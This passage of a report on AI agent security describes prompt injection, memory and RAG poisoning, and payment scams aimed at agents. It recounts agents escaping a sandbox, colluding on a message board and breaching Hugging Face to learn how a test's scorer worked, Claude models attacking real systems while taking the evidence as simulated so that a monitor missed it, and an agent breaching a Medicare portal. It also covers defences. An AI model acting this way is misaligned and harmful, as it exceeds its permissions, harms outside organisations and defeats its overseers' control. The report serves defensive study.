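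The links often sat behind a "Summarize with AI" button. Clicking it opened an assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt combined a request for a summary with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. Some prompts included whole passages of advertising for the assistant to store. Free software for making the buttons was marketed as a way to improve a company's visibility in AI answers.

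If the note is saved, the assistant may treat it as the user's own preference. A person who asks for investment advice weeks later has little reason to connect the answer with a button on a blog. The harm could also go beyond what the company intended. Microsoft points out that an assistant told to trust a whole website might also trust comments strangers posted there.

Microsoft counted attempts but did not establish how many assistants stored the notes or gave different advice as a result, so the case shows that the technique was really used but does not confirm a victim. Microsoft has added protections to Copilot and says that several earlier examples no longer work. Users of most assistants can also inspect and delete saved memories, though they have to think to check them.

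Laboratory demonstrations show that attackers can use planted memories for more than advertising. In one by Check Point Research, a user without special privileges sent an OpenClaw agent a series of ordinary-looking chat messages. The agent gradually filled its long-term memory with notes that gave this user's requests priority over its own rules. It then ran a malicious "system update" that gave the attacker control of the computer. The agent had refused the same command before its memory changed, so a test in a fresh session would have suggested that it was safe.

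In another experiment, MINJA, an attacker who could only send queries planted memories 98.2% of the time, according to the *Systematic Survey*. This figure covers only the planting. The attack causes harm only if the agent recalls the memory during a suitable task and acts on it.

### Retrieved documents

Many assistants look up documents before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The system computes a similarity score s(q, d) between the question q and each document d in a database, then gives the model the k documents with the highest scores. An attacker who can add documents to the database needs them to rank among those k and to make the model produce the output the attacker wants.

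*PoisonedRAG* (2025), by Wei Zou and colleagues, showed that this can be done with five planted texts per question, even in databases containing millions of texts. The attacker chose each question and a false answer in advance, and the attack produced that answer about 90% of the time. The size of the database gives little protection because documents on other subjects don't take up any of the k places.

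The result resembles the finding that about 250 documents can plant a simple backdoor during pretraining, but this poisoning is much easier to fix because an operator can delete a poisoned document from a database without retraining the model. The operator has to find the document first, and deleting it doesn't correct answers that an agent has already saved or acted on.

*PoisonedRAG* is a laboratory demonstration that assumes the attacker can get documents into the database. This is realistic for a system that draws on public websites or a wiki anyone can edit, but less so for a collection that a few employees maintain. Truong-Le and colleagues also describe AgentPoison, which plants content in the documents an agent consults so that a matching query diverts it from its task. Filtering out unnatural text and rephrasing the query gave only limited protection.

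### Messages between agents

Some systems divide a job among several agents. For example, one agent may read incoming email and write a summary for another, which has permission to make payments. If a hostile email misleads the first agent, its summary can carry the attacker's request to the second. The second agent never receives the email, and may trust the summary because it comes from another agent in the same system.

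In all 18 attacks in this class, one agent passes the attacker's influence to another. In one kind, described in a 2026 paper on "conjunctive" attacks, the harmful behaviour appears only when separate pieces of text come together along a particular route between agents. A filter that examines each message separately may not flag any of them. Truong-Le and colleagues therefore recommend tracing the whole path from the outside content to the final action.

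The examples they name for this class are research demonstrations. The *Systematic Survey* lists a compromised agent that corrupts its neighbours among its "production incidents", but it describes what such an agent can do and names no organisation where this happened. The risk is plausible, since Greshake and colleagues used a hostile email in 2023 to make a mock assistant forward that email to its user's contacts. Public evidence of victims is weaker for this class than for packages or skills.

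### Hostile text on the public web

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari and Acharya, 2026) measured how common prompt injections are on the web. The researchers searched 1.2 billion web addresses in the October 2025 release of Common Crawl for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. After checking the matches, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Two other sources brought the total to 15,387. The true number is probably higher, because the search would have missed injections with unusual wording.

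Website operators had placed 80.6% of the injections in the Common Crawl data on their own sites, and user comments accounted for only 1.8%. Many of the injections were meant to stop AI systems from using a site's content or to detect automated visitors, while others promoted a product or person. Google also found many harmless pranks in its own scan. About 70% of the injections in the larger collection were in parts of a page that a browser doesn't display.

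The injections seldom worked when Khodayari and Acharya ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing them. They succeeded at most 8% of the time when the model received the page as plain text, and between 0.2% and 1.1% of the time when it also received the page's structure. However, many of the injections were crude, and a model can do less harm when summarising a page than when performing a task that gives it access to money.

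Criminals have begun to target agents that can make payments. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a website disguised as the documentation for a piece of Python software. Hidden text instructed visiting agents to pay the attacker $3 for a licence supposedly needed to fix an error. The same operator had ten code repositories that linked to similar sites. In SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, Amit Banker of Zscaler suggests that the small sums may be meant to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits.

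Zscaler tested the site on an agent that could browse and pay, running it with 26 models. Four of them made the payment, which involved no real money. The agent had no spending limit and could choose its own tools, so the test was closer to a worst case than to careful use. A second site impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. No model accepted it as genuine when the real site was available for comparison, but two did under other conditions.

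Zscaler's claim that these tests demonstrate "measurable real-world impact" goes further than its evidence. The websites were real, but the test payments took place in a sandbox. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the site requested, and the site also tried to trick human visitors. The case shows real attempts to attack agents, but no confirmed victim.

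Check Point Research's detections of long malicious inputs in its customers' traffic rose about fivefold between March and May 2026 and approached 1% of the prompts it observed, while detections of short ones stayed roughly stable. Long inputs are more typical of web pages, documents and tool outputs, so Check Point considers the rise consistent with more indirect prompt injection.

There are other possible explanations. Check Point itself notes that as customers adopted agents, their prompts included more outside material, and more long inputs can mean more detections even if the share of hostile ones stays the same. Detectors also make mistakes, and if one wrongly flagged 1 prompt in 200, false alarms would account for half of a 1% detection rate.

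Check Point, Zscaler, Invariant Labs and Manifold all sell security products or services, so they benefit when customers worry about these attacks. Some of their findings are easier to check than others. The Hacker News could confirm Manifold's claim by examining the extension, and other researchers can inspect a malicious website. A detection rate from private traffic is much harder to verify, because outsiders have neither the prompts nor the detector.

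## When the agent is the intruder, 2025 to 2026

In the attacks described so far, someone turned an agent against the person using it. Agents have also broken into other organisations' systems, sometimes because their operators wanted them to and sometimes when nobody did. News reports often call all of this "AI hacking", but the causes differ:

| Situation | Source of the harmful aim | What the agent's operator wanted | Example |
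|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacking | An outsider | An ordinary task | A hostile email makes an assistant send out private files |
| Misuse | The operator | The attack itself | A spy group uses a coding agent to break into companies |
| Overreach | The agent's own way of pursuing its task | An ordinary task or a contained test | An agent breaks into a server to finish a research request |

The victim organisation may be unable to tell these situations apart. In July 2026, one victim could see that AI agents had attacked it, but not that the agents had been taking a test when they started.

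### Espionage with a coding agent

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a group was using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

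The operators chose the targets and built software that divided each attack into small tasks for several copies of Claude, each of which looked legitimate on its own. They also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defences. This was a form of jailbreaking, because the false story came from Claude's users and not from a web page or email it had read.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and preparing to exploit it, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the plan. People still made the most important decisions, including whether to use stolen credentials and which data to take.

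Most of the hacking tools were ordinary ones that anyone can download. The operation was new in how few people it needed, and Anthropic expects less skilled groups to manage similar attacks. However, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting credentials that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

Anthropic named no victims, published no evidence for its attribution, and could see only what the group did through Claude. By September 2026 it was tracking dozens of groups that misused its models, but that count includes every kind of misuse.

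### The intrusion at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 the model-sharing platform Hugging Face announced that an AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder got in with a malicious dataset that exploited flaws in the company's data-processing software. It then stole credentials and spread through several groups of internal computers over a weekend. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or datasets.

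The company notified law enforcement but did not know who was behind the attack or which model the agents used. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* described the breach as one of the first cyberattacks led by an AI agent.

Hugging Face's investigators first tried to analyse the intrusion with leading commercial models. The providers' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator submitting records of an attack from an attacker. The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, which they ran on their own computers. They finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days.

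On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a security alert led OpenAI to investigate one of its internal tests. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored on another company's service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion. OpenAI (2026) publicly accepted responsibility the next day.

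The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit software weaknesses. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had reduced their tendency to refuse such tasks. It had given the agents no direct internet access, but they could install software packages through an internal service. They reached the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in that service. Some of the agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, but a research model that OpenAI never intended to release was mainly responsible.

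### How the agents came to cooperate

OpenAI had several warnings. In May, an agent in a training run could not get a file it needed, so it left a note in the package service asking other agents for the file. Similar notes grew into a message board for agents that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. Late that month, an internal team noticed the board and some unauthorised internet access.

According to OpenAI's technical report, an alert on 27 June led security staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the message board, but the staff on call advised that it was not necessary to stop the run. A week later the agents' activity crashed the package service. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the message board, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The leaders handling the crash had not understood the board's significance.

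The agents had a new board by the evening of 8 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the board over the next five days, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent acted as a coordinator and assigned work to hundreds of others. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

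On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and shared them on the board. The agents broke into the company's servers the next day. In less than 13 hours, they went from running commands on one server to administrator-level access to several groups of computers.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one agent that called the attack "clearly unethical" in its reasoning and declined to help. Another paused when it recognised that nobody had authorised it to attack a real company, but continued after a different agent posted "GO" on the board.

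Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions from 9 to 13 July, according to the company's timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. That is about 160 actions an hour for four and a half days. The agents spent the first two days outside Hugging Face's systems, partly setting up a base on a third company's cloud service.

The agents did little damage compared with the access they gained. They ran commands on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, but the only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed related to the test. They also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services.

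### What the agents were after

Both companies at first concluded that the agents wanted to steal the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. Many of the agents could already produce the required answers by cheating, but they believed that the scorer would read the record of their actions and disqualify them. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack did nothing to improve their scores.

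Many of the tasks may have been impossible. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI had also trained the research model to be persistent, and found that the training had sometimes rewarded the model for getting around restrictions. For example, an agent in training that had to recreate a hidden program earned a high reward by breaking into where the original was stored and copying it.

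Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both independent research organisations. They took no payment from OpenAI and had access to more than a thousand full transcripts. However, they spent only six days at the company, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their account. Fortune (2026) also reported that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their findings are good evidence of what the agents did that week, but not of how OpenAI handled the earlier warnings.

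OpenAI says it already used monitors elsewhere that read a model's reasoning, and that running them on this test would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI reached this conclusion afterwards, when it knew what to look for. Detection also isn't enough by itself, since staff traced the June alert to the right test and let the activity continue.

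OpenAI shut down the research model, restricted access to its parameters and put its largest planned training run on hold. The security expert Bruce Schneier asked why US authorities were not charging the company under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. He compared the case to the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped onto other people's computers.

Soon after the first disclosures, SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advised readers to be sceptical, because a story about a dangerously capable model is also good advertising for it. Hugging Face's records and the outside investigation have since confirmed the main events.

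### Claude's attacks on real systems

Prompted by OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records and found four incidents in which Claude models had entered real systems during hacking tests. The instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

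In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and Claude used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

In July Anthropic described these incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. In September the company withdrew that explanation after restarting Mythos 5 from various points in the record and changing the evidence the model saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it generally continued the attack and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way justified continuing.

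This also matters for monitoring. One of Anthropic's newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. In an imitation of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. This environment really was simulated, so the figures may not predict what the models would do on the internet.

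### Medicare and other public websites

Unlike the incidents at Hugging Face and in Anthropic's tests, the breach of an Australian government website did not begin with an instruction to hack something. On 19 June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

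OpenAI told the government that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. It found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed "at this stage", as SBS News reported in *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

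The response took much longer than the agent's intrusion. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs, but OpenAI did not notify the Australian agency responsible until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. It emailed an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found the message almost 36 hours later. Prime Minister Albanese's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. He complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long", according to Kobie's report for IT Pro (2026), *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI*.

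Overreach can also be minor. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of behaviour on real websites and services:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form
- getting around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to avoid the limits of a tool for fetching web pages

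Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide but left the name and contact fields blank, IANS reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal impact and were much less serious than the four earlier incidents. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because Anthropic withheld some details and the names of the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic stopped giving its internal tests access to the live web.

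### Why filtering is not enough

An agent that overreaches can do as much damage as a hijacked one. In both cases, as with an agent that a spy group controls, the damage depends on which systems the agent can reach, which credentials it has or can find, and how much it can do before someone stops it. The cases differ in whether the agent has read any hostile text.

A filter for injected instructions would have found nothing in the Medicare case, because the agent was working on its user's request. It would not have stopped the espionage campaign either, because the harmful instructions came from the people Claude was supposed to obey. A provider can check its customers' requests for misuse, but that is a different task from protecting customers against instructions injected by outsiders.

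The Hugging Face case is a partial exception. Messages from other agents drew many agents into the attack, and the one agent that paused went ahead because of a message. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. Screening the messages might have kept the group smaller, but the first agents were looking for ways to cheat before the message board existed.

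Limits on access can help in all three situations because they don't depend on where the harmful aim came from. If an agent can contact only the two websites it needs for a report, a stranger cannot use the agent to send files elsewhere, and the agent cannot break into a third site to finish the job. Giving a program only the access its current task requires is called least privilege.

When attackers use an agent to break into a system, they decide what the agent may do, so the limits have to be on the victim's side. For example, a stolen credential is less useful to the attacker if it expires within an hour and opens only one database. SANS recommends short-lived credentials and least privilege for this reason, along with strict isolation for any system that runs code written by agents.

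Access limits can fail too. OpenAI had blocked direct internet access, but many of its agents shared one credential for the package service, and flaws in that service let them get around the block. OpenAI concluded that least privilege and isolation remain "as vital as ever", but that nobody should rely on a single control. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that its tests had depended largely on one control, the configuration of the test environment. A single mistake in that configuration connected Claude to the internet.

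## How agents are defended, and how well the defences hold

Developers defend agents in two main ways. They can make the model harder to deceive, by training it and by screening what it reads. They can also assume that someone will eventually deceive it, and limit what it can do when that happens. The best models resisted attacks far better in 2026 than in 2024, but persistent attackers still succeeded in tests. Limiting an agent's actions can give firmer guarantees, but it makes the agent somewhat less useful.

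### Training a model to rank instructions

A language model has no built-in boundary between data and instructions, so developers train it to behave as if it had one. In 2024 Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI described an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the developer's standing instructions above the user's request, and the user's request above text from tools. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked one.

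The training examples have to include user instructions that don't conflict with the developer's, because a model that saw only conflicts might learn to ignore everyone except the developer. If a developer tells an assistant to discuss only the company's products, the assistant should comply when a user asks for answers in Spanish, which fits the developer's instruction, but refuse when the user tells it to forget the restriction. For text from tools, a typical example pairs a request to summarise an email with an email that contains a command, and the correct answer summarises the email without obeying the command.

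### Screening what goes in and what comes out

A developer can also add a classifier, a separate model that checks web pages, emails and other tool results before the agent acts on them. If a passage looks like an injected instruction, the system can remove it, warn the user or stop the task. The agent's own model doesn't have to change, so a company can use a classifier with a model it bought from someone else.

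Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes detectors of this kind, called probes, in many of the company's products. Claude Code's default setting, auto mode, adds a classifier that checks the agent's tool calls before they run and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic argues that an attack would have to defeat both layers independently. The layers examine different things, but their failures may be related, because a hostile text that makes a harmful action look like a normal part of the task could get past both.

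### Twelve published defences

Most defences did very well when researchers tested them against a fixed list of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 of them against adaptive attacks, which adjust to the defence. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the 12. The researchers used several kinds of automated attack and ran a contest with more than 500 participants.

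| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching | Mark trusted text or repeat the user's request | Above 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a classifier | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent a second time without the user's request and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the defence |

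AgentDojo's fixed attacks had succeeded 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign, and as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching. The remaining defences did no better, including two designed mainly to stop jailbreaking. On a selected set of scenarios, an automated attack succeeded in 69%, while the contestants collectively succeeded in all of them.

The percentages don't rank the defences, because the tests differed from one defence to another. The tests also favoured the attackers, who could use a lot of computing power and, when attacking classifiers, received the classifier's confidence score, which few real attackers could see. Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. They still consider classifiers useful for stopping careless or opportunistic attackers.

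The results for Meta SecAlign resemble an old finding from image recognition. A model trained on a fixed set of attacks learns to resist those attacks, but an attacker can get past it with a different one. Training meaningfully protected image classifiers only when developers generated new attacks against the model as it learned. Developers have begun to train language models in a similar way. GPT-Red, a 2026 project, trains an attacking model against a defending one so that the defender keeps facing new attacks.

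### Resistance in 2026

Public contests produce attacks that no developer could have put in a training set beforehand. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest run by the security company Gray Swan. The 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, they had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in its reply to the user.

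About 3.2% of attack attempts succeeded, ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even Claude Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios. For every model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that contestants were running out of new attacks.

Attacks that worked on Claude Opus 4.5 also worked 44–81% of the time on each of the other models, while attacks that worked on weak models rarely worked on strong ones. A model's capability did not reliably predict how easy it was to attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a test of scientific knowledge, but attacks succeeded against Gemini almost twice as often. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that how a developer trains a model matters more to its security than the model's general ability.

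The contestants knew more than a real attacker usually would. They saw the agent's whole conversation up to that point and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause. But each attack had only one turn to work. Gray Swan has since repeated the contest several times, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and has started a three-week public contest against agents as companies deploy them.

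Gray Swan also turned successful attacks from these contests into a benchmark, which Anthropic used for its September system card. The benchmark contains 1,804 attacks. The table shows the chance that at least one attack succeeds when the attacker has 1, 10 or 15 attempts:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
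| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an attack success rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan ran the tests, but Anthropic chose which results to publish. The Claude models were tested without Anthropic's probes. In about a quarter of the tests of Fable 5.1, another safeguard passed the task to an older Claude model, which was about equally resistant.

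These attacks were fixed, like the ones that had made the 12 defences look so good. Anthropic therefore also reports an adaptive test of coding agents. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 scenarios, using earlier Claude models as targets, and then gave it 200 attempts per scenario against newer ones:

| Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios with a success, with probes |
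|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 did better than Opus 5 against the fixed attacks but worse against the adaptive attacker, so a company that chose a coding agent by the fixed-attack results could pick the weaker one. The probes cut the share of successful attempts against Fable 5.1 by more than three quarters, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in almost half of the scenarios.

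Anthropic points out that real attackers seldom know the exact setting or get 200 attempts without anyone noticing. The figures are also for an older model, since Anthropic announced its successor on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### When the attacker is also a strong model

By autumn 2026, attacks from the human contests had almost stopped working on the best models. They succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked whether this meant the problem was solved. Their attacker was a group of AI agents that had up to 320 attempts in each of 100 scenarios.

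The attacker's goal was a harmless action that had nothing to do with the user's request. In one scenario, the user asks an agent to book a tutoring session, and the attacker wants it to record made-up blood pressure readings. Kurakin and colleagues chose such goals because a model may refuse to steal a password simply because it recognises theft. A harmless goal tests whether the model knows whose instructions to follow. When Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest model tested, played the attacker, the results were as follows:

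| Defending model | Scenarios resisted for 150 attempts | Scenarios resisted for all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash was the best model outside the Claude family in Anthropic's comparison, but in this test it resisted the attacker to the end in only 6% of scenarios. The two tests aren't directly comparable, partly because the actions requested here were harmless, and a model might have refused harmful ones more often. These failures still matter because, as Kurakin and colleagues note, several harmless steps can add up to a harmful action.

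The attacker's ability made a large difference. When three weaker Gemini models played the attacker, Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack for 150 attempts. An agent that is safe from today's automated attackers may therefore become vulnerable when someone releases a better model for attackers to use, even if the agent hasn't changed.

The researchers switched off the defences that Google places around its models, so the table shows how well the models resist attacks on their own. In a smaller test with those defences on, a similar attacker using GLM-5.3, given 25 attempts per scenario, succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash.

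### Why a 1% success rate can be too high

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt has a probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

If each attack attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. Reducing the success rate per attempt to 0.1% lowers that chance to about 10%, but an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts raises it back to about 63%.

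Repeating an attack on one agent usually helps less than the formula suggests, because real attempts are not independent. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's figures for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, in a test where the agent operated a computer through its screen. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would have passed 78% after eight tries, but it took 200 tries to reach 78.6%. Some scenarios were probably easy to attack and others very hard, so later attempts often failed where earlier ones had. Safeguards lowered the figure after 200 attempts to 57.1%.

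If thousands of people use assistants with the same model and settings, an attack message that works on one assistant will probably work on many. An attacker can test messages privately on their own account and send one to victims only after it works, so the victims' email providers would never see the failed attempts.

Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", has written that stopping 95% of attacks is a failing grade in web security. A spam filter that caught 95% of spam would be quite good, because each message that gets through does little harm. The acceptable rate of successful attacks depends on what the agent can do, which is what the remaining defences address.

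### Least privilege, sandboxes and approval

Under least privilege, an email assistant that is writing a summary can read today's messages but can't send mail, delete anything or open last year's contracts. The framework can enforce this by giving the assistant a credential that only lets it read those messages and expires when the summary is finished.

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files a program can open and which computers it can contact. Both limits matter for a coding agent, because an agent that can open every file can damage the developer's work even without network access, and one that can contact any computer can send a stranger the project it is working on. The sandbox itself must also be free of serious flaws. OpenAI's agents escaped from theirs through the service that supplied their software packages.

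A human approval requirement makes the agent ask the user before it does something risky, such as making a payment. This works best when the request shows exactly what will happen. Showing an email's recipient, text and attachments may reveal an attack, whereas "Send email?" alone gives the user little to judge. Truong-Le and colleagues warn that a misled agent can give a misleading reason for its request, or divide a dangerous action into steps that each look harmless.

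### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

In June 2025 Willison gave a simple test for whether an agent is exposed to data theft. He called three properties the "lethal trifecta":

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate with the outside world

An attacker can steal data through an agent that reads untrusted content, has access to private data and can communicate externally. The EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot combined all three properties. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft, even if the model fully obeys the attacker. External communication can be hard to remove, because an agent may be able to leak data by loading an image from an attacker's server or giving the user a link to click.

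Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", from October 2025, extends the idea to other kinds of harm. It says an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in one session: it processes untrusted input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change something or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, a person should supervise the agent, or the developer should have another reliable way to check its actions.

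The table applies the rule to an email assistant:

| Version of the assistant | Property it lacks | What a hostile email could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the whole mailbox, but cannot send, delete or load anything from the web | Changing things or communicating | Distort a summary |
| Reads and sends mail, but sees only messages from verified colleagues | Untrusted input | Nothing, unless the attacker takes over a colleague's account |
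| Answers public enquiries from a separate account with no private mail | Private data | Cause false or embarrassing replies |

The last row shows a weakness that Willison pointed out soon after Meta published the rule. Meta's diagram labelled the combination of untrusted input and the power to act as "safe", but an agent can do harm without seeing anything private. Meta changed the label to "lower risk". The rule is still a useful first check, because a developer can apply it using a list of the agent's tools, without measuring how easily the model is deceived.

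The rule also has to cover everything in the session. If the first version of the assistant saves a note to memory, and a later session allowed to send mail retrieves it, untrusted input has reached an agent with the other two properties.

### CaMeL step by step

Many people want an assistant that has all three properties. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) proposes CaMeL, which tries to make such an assistant safe by separating planning from untrusted data. CaMeL builds on a design Willison suggested in 2023, in which one model can use tools but never reads untrusted text, and another reads the text but can't use tools.

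Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Priya the contract she requested at the last meeting, and adds that her address is in the meeting notes. Other people can edit those notes. CaMeL would handle the request as follows:

1. The planning model receives the user's request and a list of tools, but not the notes. It writes a short program: fetch the notes, find the contract's name and Priya's address in them, fetch the contract, and send it to that address.
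2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program one line at a time. It fetches the notes and stores them without showing them to the planning model.
3. To find the address and the contract's name, the interpreter passes the notes to a second model, which has no tools. This model has to return its answer in a fixed form, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may see it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels, so the address carries a label showing that it came from the notes.
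5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with a security policy. The policy might say that a confidential file may go only to people who already have access to it. If the address fails this check, the interpreter blocks the message or asks the user.

If a stranger inserts a command into the notes telling the model to forward the whole mailbox, the second model may be completely deceived, but it can't call the email tool, and the program has no step that forwards the mailbox. If the stranger instead replaces Priya's address with another, the program will try to send the contract there. Separating the two models can't prevent this, because sending the contract was part of the plan, but the labels and the policy can.

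Like Hardy's capabilities, the labels let the interpreter track whose authority it is acting on when it uses a value, which a single language model can't do reliably.

On AgentDojo, an agent with CaMeL completed 77% of the 97 user tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without a defence. CaMeL also typically used almost three times as many tokens, so it cost more to run.

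"Provable" here means that no hostile text can cause an action that the policy forbids, because the interpreter enforces the policy whatever the models write. Unlike a low attack success rate, this guarantee doesn't weaken as attackers try more attacks. It doesn't ensure that everything the agent tells the user is true, and CaMeL's designers treated attacks that change only the answer, such as AgentDojo's biased hotel recommendation, as out of scope.

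The guarantee also depends on a correct interpreter and a sensible policy. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) warns that software that tracks data flow is easy to get wrong where it connects to other systems, and that deliberate exceptions to its rules are hard to check. For example, if an agent saves a labelled value to a file and the label is lost, the agent may later treat the value as trusted.

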